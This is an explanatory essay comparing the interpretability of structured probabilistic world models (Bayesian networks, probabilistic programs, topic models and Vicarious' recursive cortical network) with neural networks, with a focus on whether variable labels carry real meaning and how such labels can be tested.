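# Structured probabilistic world models as readable alternatives to neural networks

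## What is a structured world model, and why expect it to be readable?

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the system's surroundings and how they change. The system uses it to predict and plan. A structured world model stores this knowledge in explicit parts, such as a graph of variables, a program, or a set of objects with rules for their motion. The usual alternative is a large neural network, which spreads the knowledge over millions or billions of numerical weights. Some researchers favour structured models because they expect people to be able to read them, trace a bad prediction to the part that caused it, and fix that part.

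The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a hand-written model of blocks on a table to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-written models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Deep learning revived the idea in learned form, though researchers still disagree about what a world model must contain and how to detect one inside a neural network. In one experiment the article describes, a language model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but its performance collapsed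 when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, which a consistent street map would have let it route around.

### The basic terms

A generative model specifies how hidden causes produce observations, and with what probabilities. The simplest example in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), by van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, is a coin that may be biased. The bias x is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that the system must infer from data. The outcome of the flip, y, is the observation. The model is the joint probability of the two:

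p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of each bias before any flip, and p(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability of the outcome for a coin with that bias. Inference goes from the observation back to the latent variable. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y). If every bias was equally likely beforehand, observing one head raises the expected bias towards heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

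The same scheme works for much more complex causes. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a program that draws Captchas, the distorted strings websites use to block bots. The latent variable is the string, the observation is the image, and inference returns a probability for each possible string. On one noisy image, the posterior was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", and a careful person would be similarly unsure between the two.

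A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables each one directly depends on. Judea Pearl's *Bayesian Networks*, written in 1997 and posted online in 2011, has a standard example with five nodes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because wetness carries the whole of that influence. Each node has a table of probabilities for its own values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

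P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

This saves a lot of space. Pearl and Stuart Russell point out in a later handbook article with the same title that a table of all possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The network's tables grow only linearly if the number of parents per node is capped.

People can draw such a graph by hand, or an algorithm can look for it. Structure learning means learning a model's variables, links or program from data, as well as its numbers. Pearl and Russell give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. Each coin's result is related to the bell, but the coins are unrelated to each other, and that pattern suggests arrows from the coins to the bell. The search is hard because there are so many possible graphs. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues,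 2025) puts the count at more than a trillion for only ten variables, even with unlabelled nodes.

A probabilistic program is computer code with random choices that defines a generative model. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) describes the languages for writing one as ordinary programming languages with two additions, a command that draws a value at random and a command that fixes an observed value. A model of a wet pavement takes five lines:

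```
rain      = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.3)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
observe(wet)
return rain
```

The first three lines define the model, the fourth supplies the evidence, and the fifth queries the posterior probability of rain. The language provides the inference procedure, so the programmer does not have to write it.

### Rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement

The answer to those five lines is easy to work out by hand. It rains with probability 0.2, the sprinkler independently runs with probability 0.3, and the pavement is wet if either happens. The model's graph has one arrow to wet pavement from rain and another from the sprinkler. The four kinds of day are rain only, sprinkler only, both, and neither.

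| Rain | Sprinkler | Pavement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | wet | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| yes | off | wet | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| no | on | wet | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| no | off | dry | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

The three wet rows add up to 0.44, and the two of them with rain add up to 0.2. So the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. If someone then sees the sprinkler running, only the two rows with the sprinkler on remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, the same as before anyone saw the wet pavement. The sprinkler accounts for the water, so the water is no longer evidence of rain. Pearl and Russell call this explaining away.

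The graph shows much of this directly. The 0.2 and the 0.3 are at their own nodes, the either-or rule is at the pavement node, and the missing arrow between rain and sprinkler means that neither affects the other. The rise to 0.45 isn't shown directly, because it comes from adding up rows. The fall back to 0.2 is more surprising, because learning about the sprinkler changes the probability of rain although no arrow joins them. To understand it, a reader has to know that evidence about a common effect makes the probabilities of its causes depend on each other.

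This matters little with four rows, but a table for thirty independent yes-or-no causes would have over a billion. Algorithms can avoid going through every row, but Pearl and Russell note that inference in general networks is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every large network.

The graph also shows where to make a change. Pearl describes a Bayesian network as a model of the environment rather than of the reasoning process, so a local change in the environment corresponds to a local change in the graph. Suppose the owner installs a controller that keeps the sprinkler off when it rains. The modeller adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler and rewrites one table, with probability 0 for the sprinkler on rainy days and 0.3 on dry ones. As anyone who understood the edit could have predicted, the probability of a wet pavement stays at 0.44 and the probability of rain given a wet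 pavement stays at about 0.45, but the probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on falls from 0.2 to 0.

Pearl uses the same property to distinguish seeing from doing. In the five-node graph, seeing the sprinkler running is evidence of a dry season and therefore against rain. Turning the sprinkler on by hand gives no evidence about the season, so the modeller represents that action by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler and setting the sprinkler to "on".

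A neural network trained on thousands of days of records could learn to give the same answers, about 0.45 for a wet pavement and about 0.2 for a wet pavement with the sprinkler on. It would compute them by multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the products and passing the sums through further layers. No weight need equal 0.2 or 0.3, and no single unit need represent rain. In large networks, individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts to divide a network into. Researchers therefore look for concepts in patterns of activity across many neurons. They have had some success, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, cautions that the network may also represent the same concept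 in other places.

### The claim of readability by construction

The sprinkler graph looks very good by comparison. Researchers who work on probabilistic programming, brain-inspired models or active inference claim that explicit variables and causal links make a model inspectable by construction, so nobody has to reverse-engineer it afterwards. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to keep its observations unsurprising under its own generative model.

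The boldest case for readability comes from active inference. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled", so a person can read their contributions directly off the model's structure. At one level, they write, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs. According to the page for ProbComp, a probabilistic-programming project, at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, people can design, debug and test probabilistic programs module by module, and the programs can report what they know, what they do not know and why. The page also says that engineers write only part of the source code, and the rest is learned from data or synthesized from natural language. It is much less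 obvious that the learned or synthesized parts have meaningful names.

Da Costa and colleagues call neural world models black boxes and list interpretability among the existing advantages of structured models. They also identify learning structure and parameters together, at scale, as the core unsolved problem. In the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people had coded the model's structure by hand. These studies are weak evidence that learned models would be interpretable, because a person who writes a structure by hand usually knows what its parts are for.

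Not all specialists in these methods expect the format to make a model readable. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a range from scientific simulators, in which a person can interpret every intermediate result, to abstract models that are much less interpretable by design but still useful for prediction. Probabilistic programs can express both. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, goes further and argues that in examples like the sprinkler, the readability comes mostly from the labels. A complicated world may also need a complicated model, whatever the format.

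### Four tests of readability

People can't settle arguments about readability unless they agree on what it means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word. He also distinguished three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability means that a person can take the whole model's input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution.

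Lipton argued that, by these standards, linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also warned against trusting a part of a model because it looks meaningful. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three kinds of transparency, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

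Readability is how far a person can trace, name, predict and edit what a model does by looking at its parts. Tracing and naming come from decomposability, predicting from simulatability, and editing from Pearl's point about local changes.

| Test | What a person must be able to do | The rain model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Follow a prediction back to the parts that produced it | Yes, with four rows of arithmetic |
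| Name | Say correctly what each part stands for in the world | Yes, because its author chose the variables |
| Predict | Work out the output for new inputs | Yes, by hand |
| Edit | Change one part and get the expected effect | Yes, as with the sprinkler controller |

A model can pass some of these and fail others. If someone renamed the three variables V1, V2 and V3, a reader could still trace the arithmetic and predict the numbers. The model would still have structural readability, which means a person can follow its form, such as its objects, links and rules, even without names. Naming readability also requires each part to have a label that correctly states what it stands for.

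Researchers can run these tests on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) showed people mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about the output, which is almost exactly the prediction test. It also asked how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. This is close to the editing test, although varying an input is a milder change than altering part of the model.

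Editing is the most demanding of the four when the person also wants to act on the model. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The label was correct, and asthma patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A doctor could have traced, named and predicted everything in that model. But a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. The model described outcomes under existing treatment, and the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed that treatment.

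### Algorithm, format and content

The learning algorithm, the format of the model and what the model has learned can each be readable without the others. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

A neural network's training procedure fits in a short piece of code, and its format is simple, consisting of layers of multiplication and addition. But knowing both doesn't tell us what the weights have come to represent. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

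A Bayesian network has a more informative format. Its arrows mark direct dependencies, and a known inference procedure operates on them. One commenter on the Alignment Forum essay wrote that it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on some big Bayesian network, even if the nodes of that Bayesian network remained obscure. Builders who start from a Bayesian network already know this much about their system, but they still have to work out what the nodes mean unless a person chose them.

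Another commenter in the same thread observed that people tend to compare hand-built symbolic models with learned neural ones. These models differ both in form and in how they were made, so the readability that people credit to the graph may come from the person who chose its contents. A fair test would compare a learned graph or program with a learned network of similar ability.

A neural network can also be written as a probabilistic program. Van de Meent and colleagues give an example in which the network's weights are latent variables to be inferred. A reader can follow every line of such a program, but the inferred weights are still numbers to which no person has attached a meaning.

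## Does a name on a variable tell us what the variable means?

A variable's name records what somebody intended it to mean, but the variable may not track that thing in the world. When an algorithm has learned the variable from data, there may be no intention to go by. In the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued that this undercuts most of the supposed advantage of explicit models over neural networks.

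### Renaming the sprinkler

Wentworth starts from Pearl's five-node graph of seasons, rain, sprinklers and wet pavements. The mathematics makes no use of those words. The five-line program for a wet pavement works just as well with meaningless names:

```
v7 = flip(0.2)
v2 = flip(0.3)
v5 = v7 or v2
observe(v5)
return v7
```

It still returns a probability of about 0.45. But someone who had never seen the original could not tell that v7 was rain. That variable could equally be burnt toast, with v2 as a low battery and v5 as a beeping smoke alarm. In Wentworth's similar example for the full graph, the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. The arrows are in the same places as in the sprinkler graph, so the same code would work for both.

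Wentworth accepts that connecting labels to real objects is not the job of a causal model, but holds that it is exactly the job of interpretability. In research on neural networks, a typical success would be to find a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The equivalent for a graph would be to delete all the labels, pick a node and work out what it stands for. Wentworth concludes that people are no better at this for graphs than for neural networks, and that a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron. The essay even suggests that the success of deep learning may be fortunate, because nobody looks at an unlabelled neuron and thinks they understand it.

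The first step is clearly right, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. The second is partly a choice of definition, because after the renaming a reader can still trace the program and predict what it does, but can only partly edit it. The reader can lower the 0.3 to 0.1 and work out that v5 becomes less likely. But if the garden's owner has installed a new sprinkler controller, the reader won't know which line to change.

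The comparison with neurons works best for latent variables. An observed variable gets its name from the data. If a column of numbers came from a rain gauge, we know that its node represents the gauge's readings, even if a blockage makes them inaccurate. A latent variable has no column of its own, so nothing outside the model fixes its name. The comparison also doesn't account for model size. A later review of the essay agreed with its main point but called the title too strong, because a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000. There is a separate dispute about how many parameters a model of the whole world would need.

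### McDermott's warning of 1976

Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language many early AI researchers used. The complaint goes back to those researchers. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* in a newsletter for AI researchers. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, later summarised it as describing three mistakes in the field, including the use of "wishful mnemonics".

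A wishful mnemonic is a name that expresses what the programmer hopes a piece of code does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what needed to be shown, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

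The same test works on stored knowledge. Some programs of the time used semantic networks, which are graphs of concepts joined by named links. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells McDermott's example of a network that represents happiness as a state of mind with an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing STATE-OF-MIND with a machine-generated symbol such as G1073, which gives the much less impressive IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). If we rename the other two words as well, we get something like G1074(G1075, G1073), and the program runs exactly as before.

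McDermott warned programmers against overrating code they had written themselves. Wentworth applies the warning to people inspecting a model made by someone else or by an algorithm. These people are in a worse position, because the programmer at least knew how little the program contained under the name HAPPINESS.

Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. Researchers gave benchmarks names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when programs beat the human scores, the press reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and programs could score well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Similarly, a good score on a test called "interpretability" may not show that a model is interpretable.

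### Why the data cannot supply the names

It might seem that enough data would settle what each latent variable stands for. A very simple model is enough to refute this. Suppose a biologist measures the beaks of birds from two species but does not record which bird belongs to which species. A mixture model treats each measurement as coming from one of two bell curves. In the notation of Stan's *Label switching in mixture models*, part of the manual for a probabilistic programming language, the probability density of a beak length y is:

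p(y) = θ · normal(y | μ₁, σ) + (1 − θ) · normal(y | μ₂, σ)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lengths in the two groups, σ is the spread within each group, and θ is the share of birds in group 1. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these densities over all the birds.

Suppose the best fit puts 30% of the birds in group 1, with an average beak length of 10 mm, and 70% in group 2, with an average of 14 mm, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 mm. The density at 11 mm is then 0.3 × 0.242 + 0.7 × 0.004, or about 0.076. If we swap the groups, so that group 1 has 70% of the birds and an average of 14 mm, the density at 11 mm is 0.7 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.242. This is the same sum in the opposite order, and the two versions also agree at every other length. Measuring another million beaks would not help us distinguish them, because each new beak has the same probability under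 both.

If the prior also treats the two groups alike, the posterior has the same symmetry:

p(θ, μ₁, μ₂, σ | data) = p(1 − θ, μ₂, μ₁, σ | data)

Statisticians call this label switching. K groups can be numbered in K! equally good ways, which is 2 for two groups but over 3.6 million for ten. This can make even simple averages misleading. Over the full posterior, μ₁ and μ₂ both average about 12 mm, a beak length that few of the birds have, and θ averages 1/2 whatever the data. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that reporting such averages, a common practice, often gives nonsensical answers. According to Stan's documentation, the only sound inferences in such a model are those that stay the same when the labels switch. These include the probability that the next beak will be longer than 13 mm, but not the average beak length "of group 1".

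The usual remedy is to require μ₁ < μ₂. A case study from Stan proves that, if the prior treats the groups alike, this constraint leaves unchanged every answer that does not depend on the labels. "Group 1" then means "the group with shorter beaks", but only because the modeller imposed the rule.

The other remedy in the case study is to give the groups different priors. If the biologist already knows that finches have beaks of about 10 mm and sparrows about 14 mm, the prior can place μ₁ near 10 and μ₂ near 14. When this knowledge is strong enough, only one numbering remains plausible, and the biologist has a reason to name group 1 "finch". The name could still be wrong, because if all the birds are sparrows from two islands, one with short beaks and one with long, the model will fit just as well and the short-beaked sparrows will be labeled "finch".

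Label switching therefore proves less than Wentworth claims. It affects only interchangeable parts, and many parts of a graph are not interchangeable. In the five-node graph, the season node has only outgoing arrows and the slipperiness node has only an incoming one, so swapping them would change the model. A node's position rules out some meanings but, as the example about sleep shows, does not narrow them down to one.

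### Meaning that designers build in

xuan, then an MIT PhD student working on probabilistic programming, replied to Wentworth in the comments. xuan agreed that methods for learning graphs and programs often produce uninformative variable names, but distinguished naming interpretability from structural interpretability. According to xuan, most learned programs are structurally interpretable because people design the space of programs that the algorithm searches. If every program in that space consists of parts that people understand, the one the algorithm finds will too.

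xuan gave two examples. In one, the space contains programs that produce handwritten characters. In the other, it contains descriptions of how a quantity varies over time, which a grammar assembles from simple building blocks. A person can look at the description the algorithm has chosen and determine whether the quantity is likely to be periodic, follow a linear trend or change abruptly at some point.

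The time-series example answers part of Wentworth's argument. "Periodic" names a mathematical property that a periodic building block has by definition. If somebody renamed the block G0034, a mathematician could still recover the old name from its formula. People can usually learn far less from a single weight in a neural network, and the formula was readable without any extra work after training.

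But "periodic" means only that the pattern repeats, whatever the cause. Suppose the algorithm finds a twelve-month cycle in monthly hotel bookings, and an analyst labels it "school holidays". The formula would be the same if the weather caused the cycle, so nothing in the program supports the analyst's label over the alternative. Designers can guarantee what the parts mean mathematically, but they can't guarantee that a part stands for a particular thing in the world, which is what Wentworth was asking about. The prior about finches and sparrows has the same limit.

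xuan was also hopeful that language models could supply informative names for learned code. Steven Byrnes replied to xuan that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwritten characters, and could lose even its structural readability. Both are predictions about systems that did not exist at the time, and neither affects the distinction itself.

### What people made of learned topics

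Experiments with topic models have tested how well people understand latent variables that nobody designed. Topic models are probabilistic models of large collections of text. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. An algorithm learns both the topics and the mixtures from unlabelled text. The learned topics have no names, so researchers name them by looking at their most probable words. A topic with "play", "film", "movie" and "theater" at the top seems to be about film and theatre.

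*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) used human participants to test whether topics are meaningful, which researchers had long taken for granted. The study fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 New York Times articles and separately to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, producing 18 fitted models. The oldest kind, pLSI, puts no constraint on how topics mix within a document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) adds a prior over the mixtures, and the correlated topic model (CTM) also allows some topics to appear together more often than others. Eight online workers with no special training did each task.

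In the first test, word intrusion, participants saw six words in random order and had to pick the odd one out. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The task is easy with dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but close to guesswork with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score was the fraction of participants who found the intruder, so guessing would give about 0.17.

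Average scores ran from roughly 0.65 to 0.80, so most topics made sense to most people, but individual topics varied a lot. People easily recognised a topic with artist, exhibition, gallery, museum and painting. Another topic had committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. A researcher who glanced at the other four words would probably have called that topic "politics" without checking further.

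The second test, topic intrusion, checked whether topics belonged with their documents. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then saw four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the document's main topics according to the model, and the fourth was an intruder with a low weight, which participants tried to identify. Each participant's score was the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's weight to the weight of the topic they chose. Choosing the intruder gave a score of zero, the best possible. Choosing a topic with a weight of 0.20 when the intruder's weight was 0.01 would give log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. People and model agreed well on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

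Chang and colleagues then compared these scores with the standard measure of quality, how well a model predicts the words of documents it has not seen. The CTM was generally the best predictor, with the highest predictive likelihood in three of the six comparisons. In five of the six, it ranked the words that actually occurred higher than the other models did. But it had the lowest human scores on both tests. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to get lower human scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that the finer-grained topics of larger models are less useful to people.

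This result counts against the expectation that learned models will stay readable as they get better, but the comparison covers only three kinds of model from one family. Part of the CTM's poor result may also come from the test, as Chang and colleagues point out. The CTM learns topics that go together, so the intruder may come from a closely related topic and fit in well enough that people would miss it even if the topic made sense.

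Word intrusion also tests only whether a topic's words belong together, not which name fits them. People can spot "apple" among the animals whether the right name for the topic is "pets", "farming" or "mammals". Topic intrusion comes closer to testing the name because it connects topics to particular documents, though participants saw only the openings of those documents.

Tests with people are slow, and Chang and colleagues proposed looking for a computational substitute. Lau, Newman and Baldwin published work on automatic scoring in 2014, and xuan has recommended both papers to researchers who study what the components of language models have learned. An automatic score is useful only while it matches people's judgments, so someone has to keep checking that it does, especially on kinds of model it was not developed for. Topic names produced by a language model need the same checking, because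 the model might well call the topic with the taxis "politics" too.

### How to check a label

A label is best treated as a hypothesis. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a neural network should be causal and falsifiable. Both requirements also apply to the label on a node in a graph. The label should imply something about how the node will behave, and some possible result should make us withdraw it.

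The easiest check uses held-out cases, examples that played no part in choosing the label. The biologist could identify the species of fifty new birds by DNA and count how often group 1 contains the finches. This would immediately expose the sparrows from two islands. The check is weaker when the new cases are too similar to the old ones. Mitchell describes how neural networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. A shortcut that works on the training data will usually work on held-out data from the same source.

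For this reason, the most informative cases are those where the labelled thing appears without the things that usually accompany it, or they appear without it. For example, a node labelled "tree" might actually respond to the colour green.

| Picture | A node for trees | A node for green |
|---|---|---|
| Oak in summer | on | on |
| Brick wall | off | off |
| Bare oak in winter | on | off |
| Lawn | off | on |

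Only the last two rows distinguish the hypotheses. If 980 of 1,000 held-out pictures are like those in the first two, the green node will score 98% as a tree detector. Twenty well-chosen pictures of winter trees and lawns would reveal more than the other 980. But someone has to think of the right alternative first, and few people would think of every one. Neural networks trained to recognise named concepts often fail this way.

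The third check is to intervene, which means changing something on purpose and watching the effect. A person can change the world or the input, for example by painting the brick wall green, or change the node itself. Changing the node is convenient in a generative model, since a person can set the latent variable, generate observations and see whether trees appear.

xuan points to work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts, which makes the second version precise for neural networks. This work compares a network with a simpler model whose parts have names. The simpler model is faithful to the network if the causal effects of its parts summarise those of the corresponding parts of the network.

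In the wet pavement example, suppose a researcher believes that a certain pattern of activity in a network represents the sprinkler. Given a day with a wet pavement and the sprinkler on, the network outputs a 0.2 probability of rain. To test this belief, the researcher replaces the pattern with the one from a day when the pavement was wet and the sprinkler was off. In the simple model, only rain could then explain the water, so the network's output should rise to 1. If it stays at 0.2, either the label is wrong or the network also stores the information elsewhere.

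An explicit graph makes this kind of test easier than it is with a neural network, because the researcher knows which variable to set and where its effects should appear. Wentworth overlooks this advantage in claiming that the two are equally hard to check. But the test only shows what role a variable plays inside the model. A graph about smoke alarms would pass if its variables had the sprinkler graph's names, so the researcher also has to compare the variable named "rain" with actual rain.

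A label that has passed all these checks applies only to one fitted copy of the model. Refitting the bird model from a different starting point can swap groups 1 and 2, leaving the name "finch" on the sparrows unless someone moves it. Fifty topics have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orderings, and refitting on new articles may also split or merge topics, so that some of the old names no longer match any topic.

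## What can be read from graphical models patterned on the cortex?

The recursive cortical network, or RCN, is a generative model of images that Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious published in *Science* in 2017. It became known for solving CAPTCHAs. The team took many of its design choices from studies of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. They fixed the meaning of some of its parts and left others to be learned, so RCN shows how much of a model can be understood from the meanings built into it.

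### How the network generates a letter

RCN handles an object's outline separately from its surface. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, give two reasons for this. Some columns of cells in the visual cortex respond mostly to contours and others to patches of surface. People can also recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

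The contour side is a hierarchy that alternates between features and pools. A feature is an on/off variable that stands for a part, such as a corner. A pool chooses among variants of a part, such as the same line segment in slightly different positions. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025), all of a pool's variants are off when the pool is off, and exactly one of its M variants is on when the pool is on, each with probability 1/M. In the paper's model of a square, the top node stands for the whole square, the features below it are the four corners, and each corner consists of four short line segments.

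Pools let the model recognise a letter whose parts have moved a little, but pools alone would also let the parts drift away from each other. For example, if a vertical stroke has five segments, and each can be to the left, in the middle or to the right, there are 3⁵ = 243 arrangements, and in many of them the stroke is broken. RCN therefore has lateral connections between neighbouring pools, which restrict them to compatible choices. If neighbouring segments may differ by at most one step, 99 arrangements remain, all fairly continuous. A segment may belong to several larger parts, so RCN gives each larger part its own copy of the segment, with separate lateral connections.

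The surface side is a grid of patches, each with a value for its appearance, such as a colour. One rule connects two neighbouring patches a and b with the variable e, which is 1 if a contour runs between them:

f(a, b, e) = 0 if a = b and e = 0
f(a, b, e) = −c if a ≠ b and e = 1
f(a, b, e) = −∞ otherwise

These are logarithms, so −∞ means an impossible combination, and the positive number c is a penalty. Appearance can change only where there is a contour, and every contour incurs this penalty. Anyone who knows the notation can read this rule without seeing any training images.

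### From pixels to an explanation

To read an image in which a B partly covers an A, the network first needs a model of each letter. *Recursive Cortical Network*, a 2021 tutorial based on the published code, describes how a simple version learns one. Sixteen filters, each tuned to edges at a different angle, turn a clean picture of the letter into an edge map. The program picks an edge, clears a small area around it, and repeats this until it has a short list of edges. An entry such as (4, 12, 30) means an edge at the fourth angle, in row 12 and column 30. The program then links pairs of edges, starting with the closest, and the resulting graph looks like the letter.

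To read the new image, the network runs the same filters and then a forward pass, which sends evidence from the edges up to the letters. To make this pass faster, the code first removes links until the graph has no loops. The pass tends to find too many letters, because it counts each edge as full evidence for every letter that could use it. The backward pass takes the best candidates, restores the full graph and sends messages in both directions until it has determined which candidates account for which edges.

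George and colleagues illustrate the second pass with three features and three pixels. Feature a turns on the first two pixels, c turns on the last two, and b turns on all three. When all three pixels are on, all three features look likely after the forward pass, but b alone would be enough. If each feature has a prior probability of 0.1, then b alone has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while a and c without b have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So b alone is the better explanation, and it accounts for the pixels that had suggested a and c, just as the sprinkler accounted for the wet pavement. The same thing happens with whole letters, where a few strokes may look like an "m" until the rest of the word shows that "un" is the better explanation.

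In the image of the A and the B, some of the A's strokes have no edges to support them. Because the B covers that part of the image, the network treats the missing edges as unknown, with a log-likelihood ratio of 0, and the A stays plausible. If nothing covered that part, the missing edges would count against the A. George described the result in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017): "this portion of the A is missing because it is behind this B." RCN also matches a finding from psychology that people recognise partly hidden objects more easily than objects with the same parts erased.

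A reader can learn several things from one set of variables. The top nodes give the letters, and the edges that belong to each letter separate it from the others and from the background. The edges that are on without any support in the image show where the hidden strokes should be, so a reader can distinguish what the network found in the image from what it filled in. When George and colleagues tested RCN on figures in which people see outlines that aren't there, it filled in outlines too, and the researchers could mark exactly which ones had no local evidence.

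Belief propagation, the message-passing method, isn't guaranteed to find the best explanation under the model when the graph has loops, and the order of the messages affects the answer. If two explanations are about equally good, a slight disturbance can switch the network from one to the other. A person can read the explanation the algorithm reached from the final variables, but has to do more work to learn whether there was a better one.

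### CAPTCHAs and scene text

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that RCN reached accuracies of 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal. A CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Tuning the model to one style raised accuracy to as much as 90%. According to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*, RCN needed only five training examples per character for its reCAPTCHA result, and people scored 87.4%.

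Neural networks had already achieved higher accuracy. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reported 99.8% accuracy on 100,000 test images of the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles, for a network trained on millions of images. RCN's advantages were that it needed little data and coped well with change. Vicarious found that a neural network trained on CAPTCHAs did badly when the letters were spaced slightly differently, while RCN was much less affected. Vicarious also compared RCN with a deep-learning system on text in real-world images. That system had used about 300 times as much data and was no more accurate.

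These results are almost a decade old and come from a narrow range of images. Letters and digits have clear outlines, and their colour and texture hardly matter. The 2021 tutorial notes that RCN needs clean training examples and can miss a chair that looks different from the one it learned. Making the pools more flexible helps with the chair but causes false detections elsewhere. In 2025 George and colleagues still listed depth and the use of information over time as possible extensions. These results don't show that RCN could model a large, varied collection of photographs or a busy street on video, so we can't infer from them whether a model that did so would still be readable.

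### Which of the network's parts have a meaning?

RCN's variables get their meanings in several ways.

| Part | Where its meaning comes from | Can a person name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | A filter for one angle at one place | Yes |
| Surface patch | Its place in the grid and its appearance value | Yes |
| Pool | The designers' rule for choosing a variant | Yes, once they know what the variants are |
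| Mid-level feature | A learned combination of smaller parts | Only after drawing it |
| Letter | The label on the training image | Yes, if the label was right |

Nobody names RCN's mid-level features, and the algorithm could learn a corner, a hook or a fragment that has no name in English. But a person can switch one on, let the model generate downwards and look at the resulting drawing. This partly answers Wentworth's challenge about unlabelled nodes. Even without labels, RCN's lowest layer is tied to places in an image, which anchors the layers above it.

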